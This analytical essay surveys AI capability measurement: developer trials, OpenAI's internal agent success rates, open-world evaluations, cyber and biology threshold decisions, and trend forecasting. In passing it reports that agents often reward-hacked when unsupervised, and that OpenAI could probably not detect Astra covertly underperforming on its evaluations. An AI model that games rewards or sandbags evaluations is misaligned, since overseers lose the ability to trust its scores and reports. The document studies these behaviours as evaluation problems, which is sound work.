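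Part of the difference probably comes from the kind of work. Many of the freelance projects involve drawings, video or sound, and agents struggle with the software people use for these. But even a model that matches experts on every GDPval task might not be able to replace them. A professor, for instance, also teaches, advises students and deals with administrators, and a model that takes over some of these tasks changes the job without doing all of it.

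### Programmers with and without AI

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for about five years on average. They listed 246 tasks that they needed to do anyway, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI tools on each one.

This trial produced the 19% slowdown that Bengio and colleagues cite. The developers had expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Random assignment makes this good evidence about those developers, projects and tools. It is weaker evidence about programmers who are new to a project, because they have more to gain from a model that can explain the code.

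METR then repeated the experiment with newer models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) suggests that these models speed developers up materially, but METR no longer considers the method reliable. Some developers declined to take part, or kept some tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to help and didn't want to risk having to work without it. So the true speedup was probably larger than the raw data show.

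Suppose AI would halve the time for five of a developer's ten two-hour tasks and make no difference to the others. It would save five hours out of 20, or 25%. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks where AI helps, the study covers 12 hours of work and AI saves only one hour, or about 8%. Random assignment can't correct this, because it ensures a fair comparison only among the tasks that developers submit.

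Many developers had also begun running several agents at once. A developer who works on three tasks in parallel and finishes them all in two hours has spent an average of 40 minutes on each. A study that times each task separately would record two hours for each and miss the gain.

Speed also matters less if the code isn't good enough to use. In March 2026, METR published a study in which maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed AI-written patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. They would have rejected roughly half of them. A model that passes the tests on 60% of items might therefore produce an acceptable patch for only about 30%.

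The models might have done better than that lower figure if the agents had been able to respond to comments from a maintainer and revise their patches, as human contributors normally do. The study also covered only a few projects and agents from 2024 and 2025. Its main lesson for reading benchmark scores is that patches that passed a project's own tests were often still not good enough for its maintainers.

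### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published estimates of how often its agents complete the tasks its researchers give them. The figures in its November 2026 report count only tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

| Estimated human working time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. The highest and lowest of these rates cover 1 August to 18 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, also gives rates of 72% for answering technical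 questions and 29% for building the environments used to train and test models.

For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Agents therefore did better at watching, explaining and analysing than at building, even though coding is usually considered their strength.

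These rates depend on how OpenAI decides what counts as a success. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to sort tasks into successes and failures, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 40 out of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The uncertain tasks probably include much of the work that is hardest to check.

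OpenAI updated its method for November, so the two reports' figures are not directly comparable. The September report also included successes that needed human help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

Task lengths are also estimates. If OpenAI puts a ten-hour task in the four-to-eight-hour group, a failure on it makes the agents look worse at shorter tasks than they are.

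### When people change what they delegate

The success rate for two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, but OpenAI warns that researchers may also have changed which tasks they give to agents. Such a change can raise the success rate even if the agents don't improve.

Suppose agents' success rates stay fixed at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on a certain kind of coding task. If researchers delegate one monitoring task for every four coding tasks, the overall success rate is about 36%. If they learn what agents are good at and delegate equal numbers of each, it rises to 52%.

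OpenAI's September report gives some reason to suspect this. Between January and August, researchers' use of agents grew notably for technical help and monitoring runs, the two tasks with the highest success rates in the November breakdown. But researchers had also begun to delegate longer and higher-level work, which would tend to lower the average. It isn't clear how much either change affected tasks of two to four hours.

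OpenAI could separate the effect of better agents from that of better delegation by weighting October's success rate on each kind of task by that task's share of the work in March. If agents had improved at each kind of work, the overall rate would still rise. OpenAI could also save a sample of tasks from March and run the new agents on them, although recreating the code and data as they were in March might be difficult.

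A success rate on delegated tasks also doesn't measure the share of a company's research that agents do. If researchers delegate 30% of their work and agents complete half of that, agents do 15% of the total. Anthropic tries to measure this share directly. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026), Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, with work weighted by the time people would need to do it. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings, and it can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%.

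### Naam's gap of 33 to 41 times

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate the length of task that AI can do. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates at the same success rate are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

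Naam inferred those longer horizons from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not from METR measurements, using the rule of thumb that five points on the index equal one doubling of the 80% horizon. The last measurement on the METR chart he discusses is Mythos Preview's 4 hours. His estimate is about 15 times that for OpenAI and 27 times for Google. These multiples are probably too low, because the leading models have improved since then, but they show how much the larger figures depend on the conversion.

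Timing probably explains only a small part of the gap. A company's records may cover several months and include work by older models, whereas the benchmark estimate is for the best model. If horizons double every four months, a two-month difference would account for a factor of about 1.4. Google has published data for only one period, so its trend is unknown.

Expertise could explain much more. Naam allows for experts having up to a tenfold advantage. If the internal times are for people who know the work well, a tenfold advantage would alone reduce his multiples to between three and four, but a threefold advantage would leave them at 11 and 14.

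The tasks also differ, because a researcher's request may be ambiguous or impossible. Naam raised his estimate for OpenAI to allow for such requests and for faults in the agents' tools. But OpenAI's November figures still don't count a task as a success if the agent needed one short clarification. METR avoids most of these clarifications by writing better instructions.

The choice of an 80% success rate also makes a large difference. A logistic curve like METR's can be fitted to OpenAI's two success rates for each month, taking the middle of each time range on a logarithmic scale (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours). It gives these rough horizons:

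| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon for October matches Naam's, but this is partly luck, because his figure includes adjustments and the curve is based on only two points. METR's lower bound of 16 hours for Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is about seven times OpenAI's 50% horizon in October. A tenfold difference in expertise could explain that entire gap. If the newest models have horizons of about 40 hours, as The Information reported, the gap is 18-fold.

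Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends predict. In the rough calculation, the 80% horizon rose only about 30% from March to October. But the 50% horizon rose 2.6-fold, doubling every five months, which is not much slower than METR's trend. Changes in delegation may have affected both figures, and the 80% horizons are extrapolations to tasks far shorter than two hours.

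The curve became flatter because agents improved a lot on long tasks but apparently much less on short ones. That could happen if some short tasks contain an obstacle that even very capable agents can't get past, such as a missing permission or an unclear request. When a curve is this flat, small errors in the success rates change the horizon a lot. If both October rates were ten points higher, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes instead of 16.

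Naam is right that people shouldn't read benchmark hours as hours of an employee's work. His focus on an 80% success rate also makes sense for work that nobody will check carefully. But the size of the gap is uncertain, because reasonable choices of model, success rate and human expert give multiples from about 1 to 41.

### Doing research and judging it

One Useful Thing describes a research task that suited Claude Sonnet 4.5 well. In 2025, the model was given an economics paper and its data archive and asked to reproduce the findings. It converted the statistical code from one programming language to another, worked through the results and reported that it had reproduced the findings. Spot checks and a second run by GPT-5 Pro supported this conclusion. Several other papers gave similar results, but large files or problems with the archives prevented some attempts.

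Checking a paper in this way is valuable and would take a person many hours. But the paper already states the question, the method and the expected result, so the model doesn't have to decide what is worth studying or recognise an important finding. Success at this task is therefore only weak evidence that a model could run a research project.

OpenAI's interviews with its staff suggest a similar difference. The researchers who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, attributed all the central ideas they identified behind GPT-6 Astra to people. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that this changed somewhat with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. One researcher credited Codex, the company's coding agent, with key insights. Another said that his main idea worked well only after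 Codex suggested a change.

Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named for both models. Some complained that agents lack "research taste" and produce "AI slop", meaning poor work that needs close review. TechRadar also reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct. These accounts are recollections from people who may undervalue an agent's contribution or overvalue their own, but the accounts are consistent with the low success rates for several kinds of building work.

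### Open-world evaluations

Some evaluators now give agents a few large tasks under realistic conditions instead of hundreds of small ones. Kapoor and colleagues call these open-world evaluations and describe them by five criteria:

- The agent works with live users, services or platforms.
- The task would take a person days or weeks and has many steps that depend on each other.
- There are few enough tasks for people to examine each one closely.
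- People may help when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested.
- Evaluators judge the agent mainly by studying a detailed record of what it did.

An evaluation doesn't need to meet all five. Anthropic had Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that turns code in the C language into instructions a computer can run, and the result could compile the core of the Linux operating system. The agents worked in a closed environment, but Kapoor and colleagues include the project because it was a single long task with human help and a qualitative assessment. They don't automatically include impressive examples of ordinary agent use. Anthropic's search for security flaws in the Firefox browser, for example, was mainly meant to fix the flaws, not to find out what the agents could do.

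Detailed records reveal things that a single score would hide. In the App Store experiment, developing the app accounted for only $25 of the cost, and the agent later found a cheaper way to work without being asked. The experiment also suggested that agents might soon submit apps in large numbers, so Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple four weeks before publishing.

In the evaluations reviewed, agents can often keep a long coding project on course if they have a well-designed harness. They are much less dependable when they have to use a computer by looking at the screen. In one set of tests, the tasks they could manage this way were ten to a hundred times shorter than those they could manage in text. Reward hacking was common when agents worked without supervision, and human help often determined whether a run succeeded.

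These evaluations are hard to repeat because the conditions keep changing. Apple may revise its rules, and a later agent may find a published account of how an earlier one succeeded. Another team might also give the agent more help, or help at a different point, which makes it hard to tell how much the agent achieved by itself. Repeating an evaluation can also be expensive. The compiler project cost about $20,000, so running it 100 times to estimate a success rate would cost about $2 million.

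With so few runs, luck can matter more than the difference between two agents, so open-world evaluations are a poor way to rank models. The records may also contain hundreds of millions of tokens, and both people and software may miss something important in them. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that evaluators state beforehand which ability they want to measure, record every intervention, monitor the agent as it works, and publish the records and costs. Others could then check the conclusions even if they couldn't repeat the experiment.

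### Where tests understate ability

Some incidental obstacles that lower an agent's score would hardly matter to someone working with it. If a CAPTCHA stops the agent, for example, a person could solve it in a minute. But an automatic test gives the agent no credit for the rest of its work, and neither does a success rate that excludes every task with human help.

OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily, despite success rates below 50% on longer tasks. In October, the average researcher ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour working days each day. In one of the company's surveys, 27 of 28 researchers preferred its latest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer using a model from 2024. In another, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's staff to keep the best coding agents for three months.

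Long running times don't prove that the work was useful. The survey questions were hypothetical, and people can misjudge how much AI helps them, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did. Changes in what people do are more persuasive. According to OpenAI's September report, requests for help fell on one of its main technical support channels, with no sign that people had moved to another channel staffed by humans. Attendance also fell in 2026 at regular sessions that several teams held to help researchers with their experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

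## Ruling a dangerous capability in or out

Tests can understate what a model does in practice, so a low score doesn't prove that the model is safe to release. Developers still have to decide whether each new model has reached one of their capability thresholds. They can rule the capability in, rule it out, or admit they can do neither.

One well-documented success can rule a capability in if the task was as hard as the threshold requires and nobody helped the model with the hard part. Ruling a capability out takes hard tests, strong elicitation, many failed attempts and a margin for techniques developed later.

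### A simulated attack on a company network

AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The table combines results from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which followed in May 2026.

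| Model | Full takeovers |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to rank these models. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from 7% to 65%, and six in ten with a rate from 26% to 88%. But a single complete takeover is enough to show that a model has the capability.

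AISI limits the claim to small, weakly defended networks that the attacker has already entered. The simulation has no human defenders or security software, and the model isn't penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. *AgentCyberRange* (June 2026) tested models on simulated networks that did have defences, including honeypots, which are fake targets that expose an intruder. The models completed a fair share of the attacks, but they triggered honeypots, left warning signs and performed inconsistently between runs. The study, which predates GPT-6 Astra, concludes that models could not yet reliably carry out an attack from start to finish.

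A failed evaluation can seem to rule out a capability that a later version of the model demonstrates within weeks. The April version of Mythos Preview never completed "Cooling Tower", AISI's second simulated network, which includes the kind of systems that control industrial equipment. AISI warned against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. By May, a later version had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

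Failures by weaker models are also hard to interpret. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, got about as far through The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5 before stalling. AISI couldn't tell whether such models lack the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to stick to a long plan. A better harness might fix the second problem. Ten failed attempts are also less reassuring when the model is cheap, because an attacker can afford to keep trying. A full-length attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 but only $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another downloadable model.

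### How OpenAI reached "Critical"

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach that level:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human intervention.
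- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI had not yet shown that Astra could do either, but after preliminary tests and consultation with experts, it could no longer rule either out. So it paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and monitored all use of Astra as an agent.

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had the capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. Descriptions of those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In expert-led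 assessments, Astra built an attack that let a web page run commands on the computer displaying it. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user full control.

The new flaws are the strongest evidence, because Astra can't have memorised them and the software's makers can confirm they are real. But they don't show that Astra meets the whole definition, which requires a wide range of successes, across "many" systems and "all severity levels", with no human intervention. OpenAI claims that Astra can work "without a person guiding each step", which is a weaker condition. If an expert chose the target and pointed out promising code, that person did part of the work.

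Outside testing had more mixed results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes 226 challenges on real, current software and devices with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Astra found new flaws in a widely used database and a common browser, although the testers had switched off the browser's sandbox, which normally confines such attacks. It solved none in the hardest group of challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

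OpenAI reports successful attacks on targets that it calls hardened. OpenAI and Irregular may have chosen different targets or meant different things by "hardened". If OpenAI's attacks work, Irregular's failures suggest that Astra beats strong defences only some of the time. That makes the "many" in OpenAI's definition the least certain part of the finding. Before Astra was announced, David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, warned in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that evaluators were "very far away" from measuring what models could do in real environments.

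### A laboratory trial with novices

Evaluators can't ask anyone to make a dangerous pathogen, so they test the skills that such work would need. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Without being taught the methods, they attempted five tasks that together model building a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and about half, chosen at random, could also use the leading models of summer 2025 with the safety filters off.

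Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The trial had only nine successes, so it could have detected only a very large effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they saw, an AI system that doubled the odds of completion would raise the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a trial of this size would detect that increase only about 36% of the time.

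Other measurements suggest that AI helped modestly. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a moderate drop in the success rate to more than a doubling. The researchers added this pooled analysis because so few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than an analysis planned in advance.

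The trial is reasonable evidence that mid-2025 models did not enable most novices to do this work within eight weeks, but it is much weaker evidence about later models. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes. Users may also get better at using models, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Even so, better models may not remove every obstacle. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching. Hong and colleagues caution against using the result as an estimate of worst-case risk. An average over 77 people could also hide a large benefit to a few of them.

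### Decisions about biological risk

Models in 2025 already outperformed experts on some written biology tests, but their help in the laboratory was too small for the trial to detect. A high score on a written test is therefore weak evidence that a model would help a novice.

OpenAI relied mainly on such tests to decide whether Astra could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, its High threshold for biology. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the model's scores with levels based on experts' results:

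| Test | Expert-based level | Astra | Astra, refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions, and scoring a refusal as wrong would make it look like ignorance. Counting every refusal as correct gives the highest score the model could have got by answering. On the 60 tacit-knowledge questions, Astra gave 38 correct answers and refused about 16. If it had answered those 16 as accurately as the other 44, it would have scored about 86%, still above the experts' level.

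Astra passed three of the four levels, so OpenAI treated it as High. The company calls this a precaution and accepts that further laboratory studies might change the conclusion. Two of the tests may also be saturated, in which case they can't measure how much Astra has improved on the models the novices used.

OpenAI also ruled out its Critical level for biology, which covers helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or completing the whole process without people. Astra did not reach that level on any of four tests of biological design. OpenAI reports results for a version of Astra that it had not trained to refuse, which makes the low scores more convincing. But three of the tests are new, and OpenAI expects to change its methods and thresholds. The argument also assumes that a model that can't do biological design can't provide the dangerous help, which is false if an expert can supply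 the missing skill.

Anthropic makes a similar distinction between CB-1, for known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2, for new ones. In June 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. Such a judgement depends on both test scores and how much help the company thinks an attacker would need.

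### When automated tests run out

Anthropic had used automated tests to rule out dangerous levels of AI research ability in earlier models, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of these tests in early 2026. The threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The company asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could do this, and they said no.

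People who use a model every day see failures that a benchmark misses, and the researchers were asked about the threshold itself rather than a substitute for it. But sixteen people are a small sample. Even if they were a random sample of Anthropic's researchers, a unanimous "no" would be compatible with about 17% of all its researchers saying yes. The main weakness, which a larger survey wouldn't fix, is that the researchers could all be wrong, as the programmers in METR's 2025 trial were about how much AI helped them. Anthropic's researchers also know that a "yes" could delay their own company's product.

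Expert judgement is more convincing when it produces evidence that others can check. The experts who tested Astra's hacking produced working attacks, whereas a researcher who answers "no" in a staff survey gives only an opinion. Anthropic could strengthen such a survey by keeping answers anonymous and asking for specific tasks that the model fails, so that other people could test it on them. Outsiders with access to internal evidence, as METR later had at Anthropic, can also question the staff's reasoning.

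In the Astra system card, OpenAI judged that the model was below the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI also acknowledged that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly. It found this by instructing Astra to hide its underperformance, so the result isn't evidence that Astra did so on its own. But the result does weaken any conclusion that rests on low scores, including the judgment that Astra is below the High threshold.

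### Whether evaluations can ever rule a danger out

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that more thorough testing won't solve this problem as long as evaluators judge models only by their observed behaviour. They accept that a model's success on a test establishes a lower bound on its ability. Like Redwood Research, they think evaluators who are better than attackers at drawing out a model's abilities could in principle assess the risk of misuse. They add that evaluators might not match a hostile government and would lose their advantage if someone stole the model.

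Some researchers argue that testing cannot establish an upper bound on a model's abilities. In one of their examples, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one class of software flaws on a benchmark. With a new harness, the same model exploited 71% of them on the first try and all of them when allowed several attempts. The researchers worry most about a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that nobody has found. Testers may also fail to look for the right danger.

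Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that developers will get an early warning. Developers look for simpler "precursor" abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. The warning comes too late if a model gains both between two rounds of testing, or if a single advance produces both at once.

They conclude that evaluations should not be the main basis for policy, and that developers should set red lines well below the level of real danger and stop when a model crosses one. Their earlier paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), argues that regulators should require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and that development should halt if they can't.

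Some evaluators agree that nobody can guarantee an upper bound but think a probabilistic one would be enough. They would estimate how much a model's score is likely to rise with more effort and better techniques, then act if the top of the likely range crosses the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is a score of 50%, and a model scores 20% after testers have spent $1 million on elicitation. In past projects, each tenfold increase in effort added 8 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4. If the gains are independent and roughly normal, the score has a 95% chance of staying below about 35% with ten times the effort, 45% with a hundred times and 55% with a thousand times. The developer could then rule the capability out for an attacker who can spend $100 million, but not for one who can spend $1 billion.

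Probabilistic bounds are a better basis for decisions than demanding certainty, but they are only as reliable as the record of past predictions behind them. A jump from 5% to 71% would be practically impossible under the assumptions in the example, yet GPT-4 Turbo made one. Evaluators would need to keep checking old predictions against what people later achieved, and widen their margins when the predictions were wrong. Even a good record wouldn't help with dangers that nobody has tested for, or with a model that deliberately underperforms on tests. The bounds are therefore most credible for misuse by people with limited resources, when the developer keeps control of the model.

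### Precaution and its costs

How much doubt a developer should tolerate depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If releasing a dangerous model without restrictions would do 100 times as much harm as needlessly restricting a safe one, restrictions are worthwhile whenever the chance of danger exceeds about 1% (1/101). On those numbers, OpenAI was right to act in August, when it could only say that it couldn't rule out the danger. But few evaluations can bring the estimated chance below 1%, so developers following this rule would restrict almost every strong model. The ratio of 100 is only an assumption, and it falls as the restrictions become more burdensome.

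OpenAI admits that Astra's safeguards will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and even long tasks unrelated to security. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), people using ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review a flagged action, but a flagged task stops for customers who run Astra through their own software.

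Even an accurate monitor will mostly interrupt innocent users if misuse is rare. Suppose one task in 10,000 is an attack, and the monitor flags 90% of attacks and 1% of everything else. In a million tasks, it would stop 90 attacks and about 10,000 legitimate tasks. That many interruptions might be acceptable to prevent a serious attack, but not to stop minor mischief.

Restrictions can also keep a model from defenders who would use it to find and repair flaws. AISI estimates that downloadable models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months in cyber ability, although it doesn't know whether they will match the latest jumps as quickly. Withholding a model from attackers gives defenders some time, but they can make little use of that time without the model. OpenAI began with a small group of testers and plans to give more defenders access later, but this approach makes sense only if those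 defenders don't have to wait long.

Developers can limit the harm from a false alarm by choosing reversible measures. OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra, later resumed it, and released the model with its most dangerous functions restricted. It could relax its biology safeguards if new laboratory trials showed little benefit to novices. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can't reverse that decision, so it needs much stronger evidence that the model is safe.

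## Forecasting from uneven measurements

Developers and governments also have to prepare for models that nobody has trained yet. To estimate when models will have an ability, a forecaster chooses a measure, extends its trend, and decides what score would show that a model has it. Each choice can move the estimated date by years, and in some forecasts by decades.

### How scoring can hide steady progress

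If a task requires getting ten independent steps right, and a model gets each one right with probability p, its chance of completing the task is p^10.

| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

An improvement from 80% to 95% per step raises the task score from 11% to 60%. The earlier improvement from 50% to 80% was twice as large in percentage points but added only 11 points to the task score. A forecaster who counted only completed tasks would have seen little progress then and might have concluded that the ability was far off.

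Researchers disagree about how many sudden abilities this explanation accounts for. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Small versions of GPT-3, for example, scored close to zero on three-digit addition, but the largest versions did much better. If abilities really appear like this, nobody can forecast them by extrapolating from small models' scores.

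Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that scoring methods caused most of the apparent jumps in ability. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct sums, its scores rose smoothly with model size. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. They also made image models seem to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

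Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and thought it incomplete, because some jumps occurred on tasks with a single short answer. Later work partly supports them. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by how well they predicted text rather than by size. On several benchmarks, scores were no better than guessing until text prediction passed a certain point, even under smooth scoring rules. Scoring therefore explains many sudden abilities, but probably not all.

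OpenAI had mixed success when it tried to forecast GPT-4's abilities in 2023. It predicted GPT-4's pass rate on a set of coding problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. The forecast used the logarithm of the pass rate, which changes more smoothly than the pass rate itself. For example, if a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, its pass rate is p^10, which stays near zero and then bends sharply upward as p rises. The logarithm is 10 × log p, which removes the sudden bend. But on a task about judging past bets, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

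Measuring steps separately gives earlier warning, but an average over steps can mislead. If a model gets nine steps right 99% of the time and the tenth only 5% of the time, its average is about 90%, and the formula predicts that it will complete 33% of tasks, when it will actually complete fewer than 5%. A forecaster needs to know the success rate on the hardest step, which also matters most to users, since one wrong step invalidates a proof.

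### Turning a trend into a date

Time horizons avoid part of this problem because they cover tasks of many lengths. If the horizon doubles every d months, the wait for a longer horizon is

d × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its time horizon at 16 hours or more. Going from 16 hours to 200, or five working weeks, takes log₂(12.5) = 3.64 doublings. At the 3.6 months per doubling that Kinniment and colleagues estimated, that would take 13.1 months, so the horizon would reach 200 hours around April 2027. The ends of their interval, 2.1 and 4.9 months per doubling, give 7.7 and 17.9 months, or a range from November 2026 to September 2027.

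The starting point is also uncertain. If Mythos Preview's horizon was really 32 hours, every forecast date is one doubling time, or 3.6 months, earlier. An error in the doubling time has a larger effect the further ahead the forecast goes. For a target ten doublings away, the same interval for the doubling time gives a wait of 21 to 49 months.

In its first extrapolation, in March 2025, METR projected that AI would reach a horizon of a working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. The best model then had a horizon of about an hour, so the horizon had to double 7.4 times. That would take until the middle of 2029 if each doubling took seven months, but only until about May 2027, two years earlier, if each took 3.6 months.

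METR has been more cautious about research. Its *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* suggests that, if trends hold, agents may match people at challenging research projects lasting months "in under a decade". Agents could still handle month-long software tasks much earlier, because research also involves deciding what to study and judging the results.

In 2025, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* warned against using METR's trend to predict when AI will be able to replace most workers. By 2018, language models had beaten people on a reading comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks. Older trends also didn't predict progress in other abilities. Someone tracking speech recognition scores in 2013 could have forecast the next two years of progress in that field, but not the rapid gains in reading comprehension after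 2016.

### When the trend itself bends

A curve with a constant doubling time is only one of those that fit the data. Epoch AI also tried curves with shrinking doubling times, including a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity on a particular date. Curves that fit the same past data can give very different forecasts. The table starts from 16 hours, with a first doubling that takes 3.6 months.

| Each later doubling takes | Wait for 200 hours | Wait for about 16,000 hours |
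|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the one before | 11 months | 23 months |
| The same time | 13 months | 36 months |
| 10% more time than the one before | 15 months | 57 months |

The three curves are four months apart at 200 hours, which is less than the uncertainty in the doubling time. At 16,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work, they are almost three years apart. Epoch AI never tested its curves more than twelve months ahead, so its results can help a forecaster choose a curve for next year, but not for 2030.

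Knowing why progress sped up would help forecasters, since some causes can't last. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that doubling times would return to seven months during 2026 or 2027, because developers couldn't keep raising the share of computing power they spent on reinforcement learning once it was a large part of the total. Two years at 3.5 months per doubling would still leave horizons about ten times longer than two years at seven months. METR's November estimate shows no slowdown, but the predicted period has another year left.

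The same post guessed that models would need horizons of about six months before they could double the speed of a company's research, and estimated that they would reach that length in early 2028 if the pace of early 2026 continued through 2027. METR estimated a doubling of progress inside Anthropic in October 2026, when the longest publicly reported horizon was about a working week. Anthropic's unreleased models may have had longer horizons, but probably not six months. A forecaster can therefore predict the trend correctly but misjudge when it will start to have consequences.

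### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. In thezvi's extracts, METR says it received data including test scores for unreleased models, computing power used in training, spending on agents, and records of how much each training method had improved. METR also conducted about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information as too sensitive.

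The main published measure is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR estimates that the pace of progress has doubled overall, with a wider range of 1.3 to 3 times because METR also accounts for doubts about the index itself.

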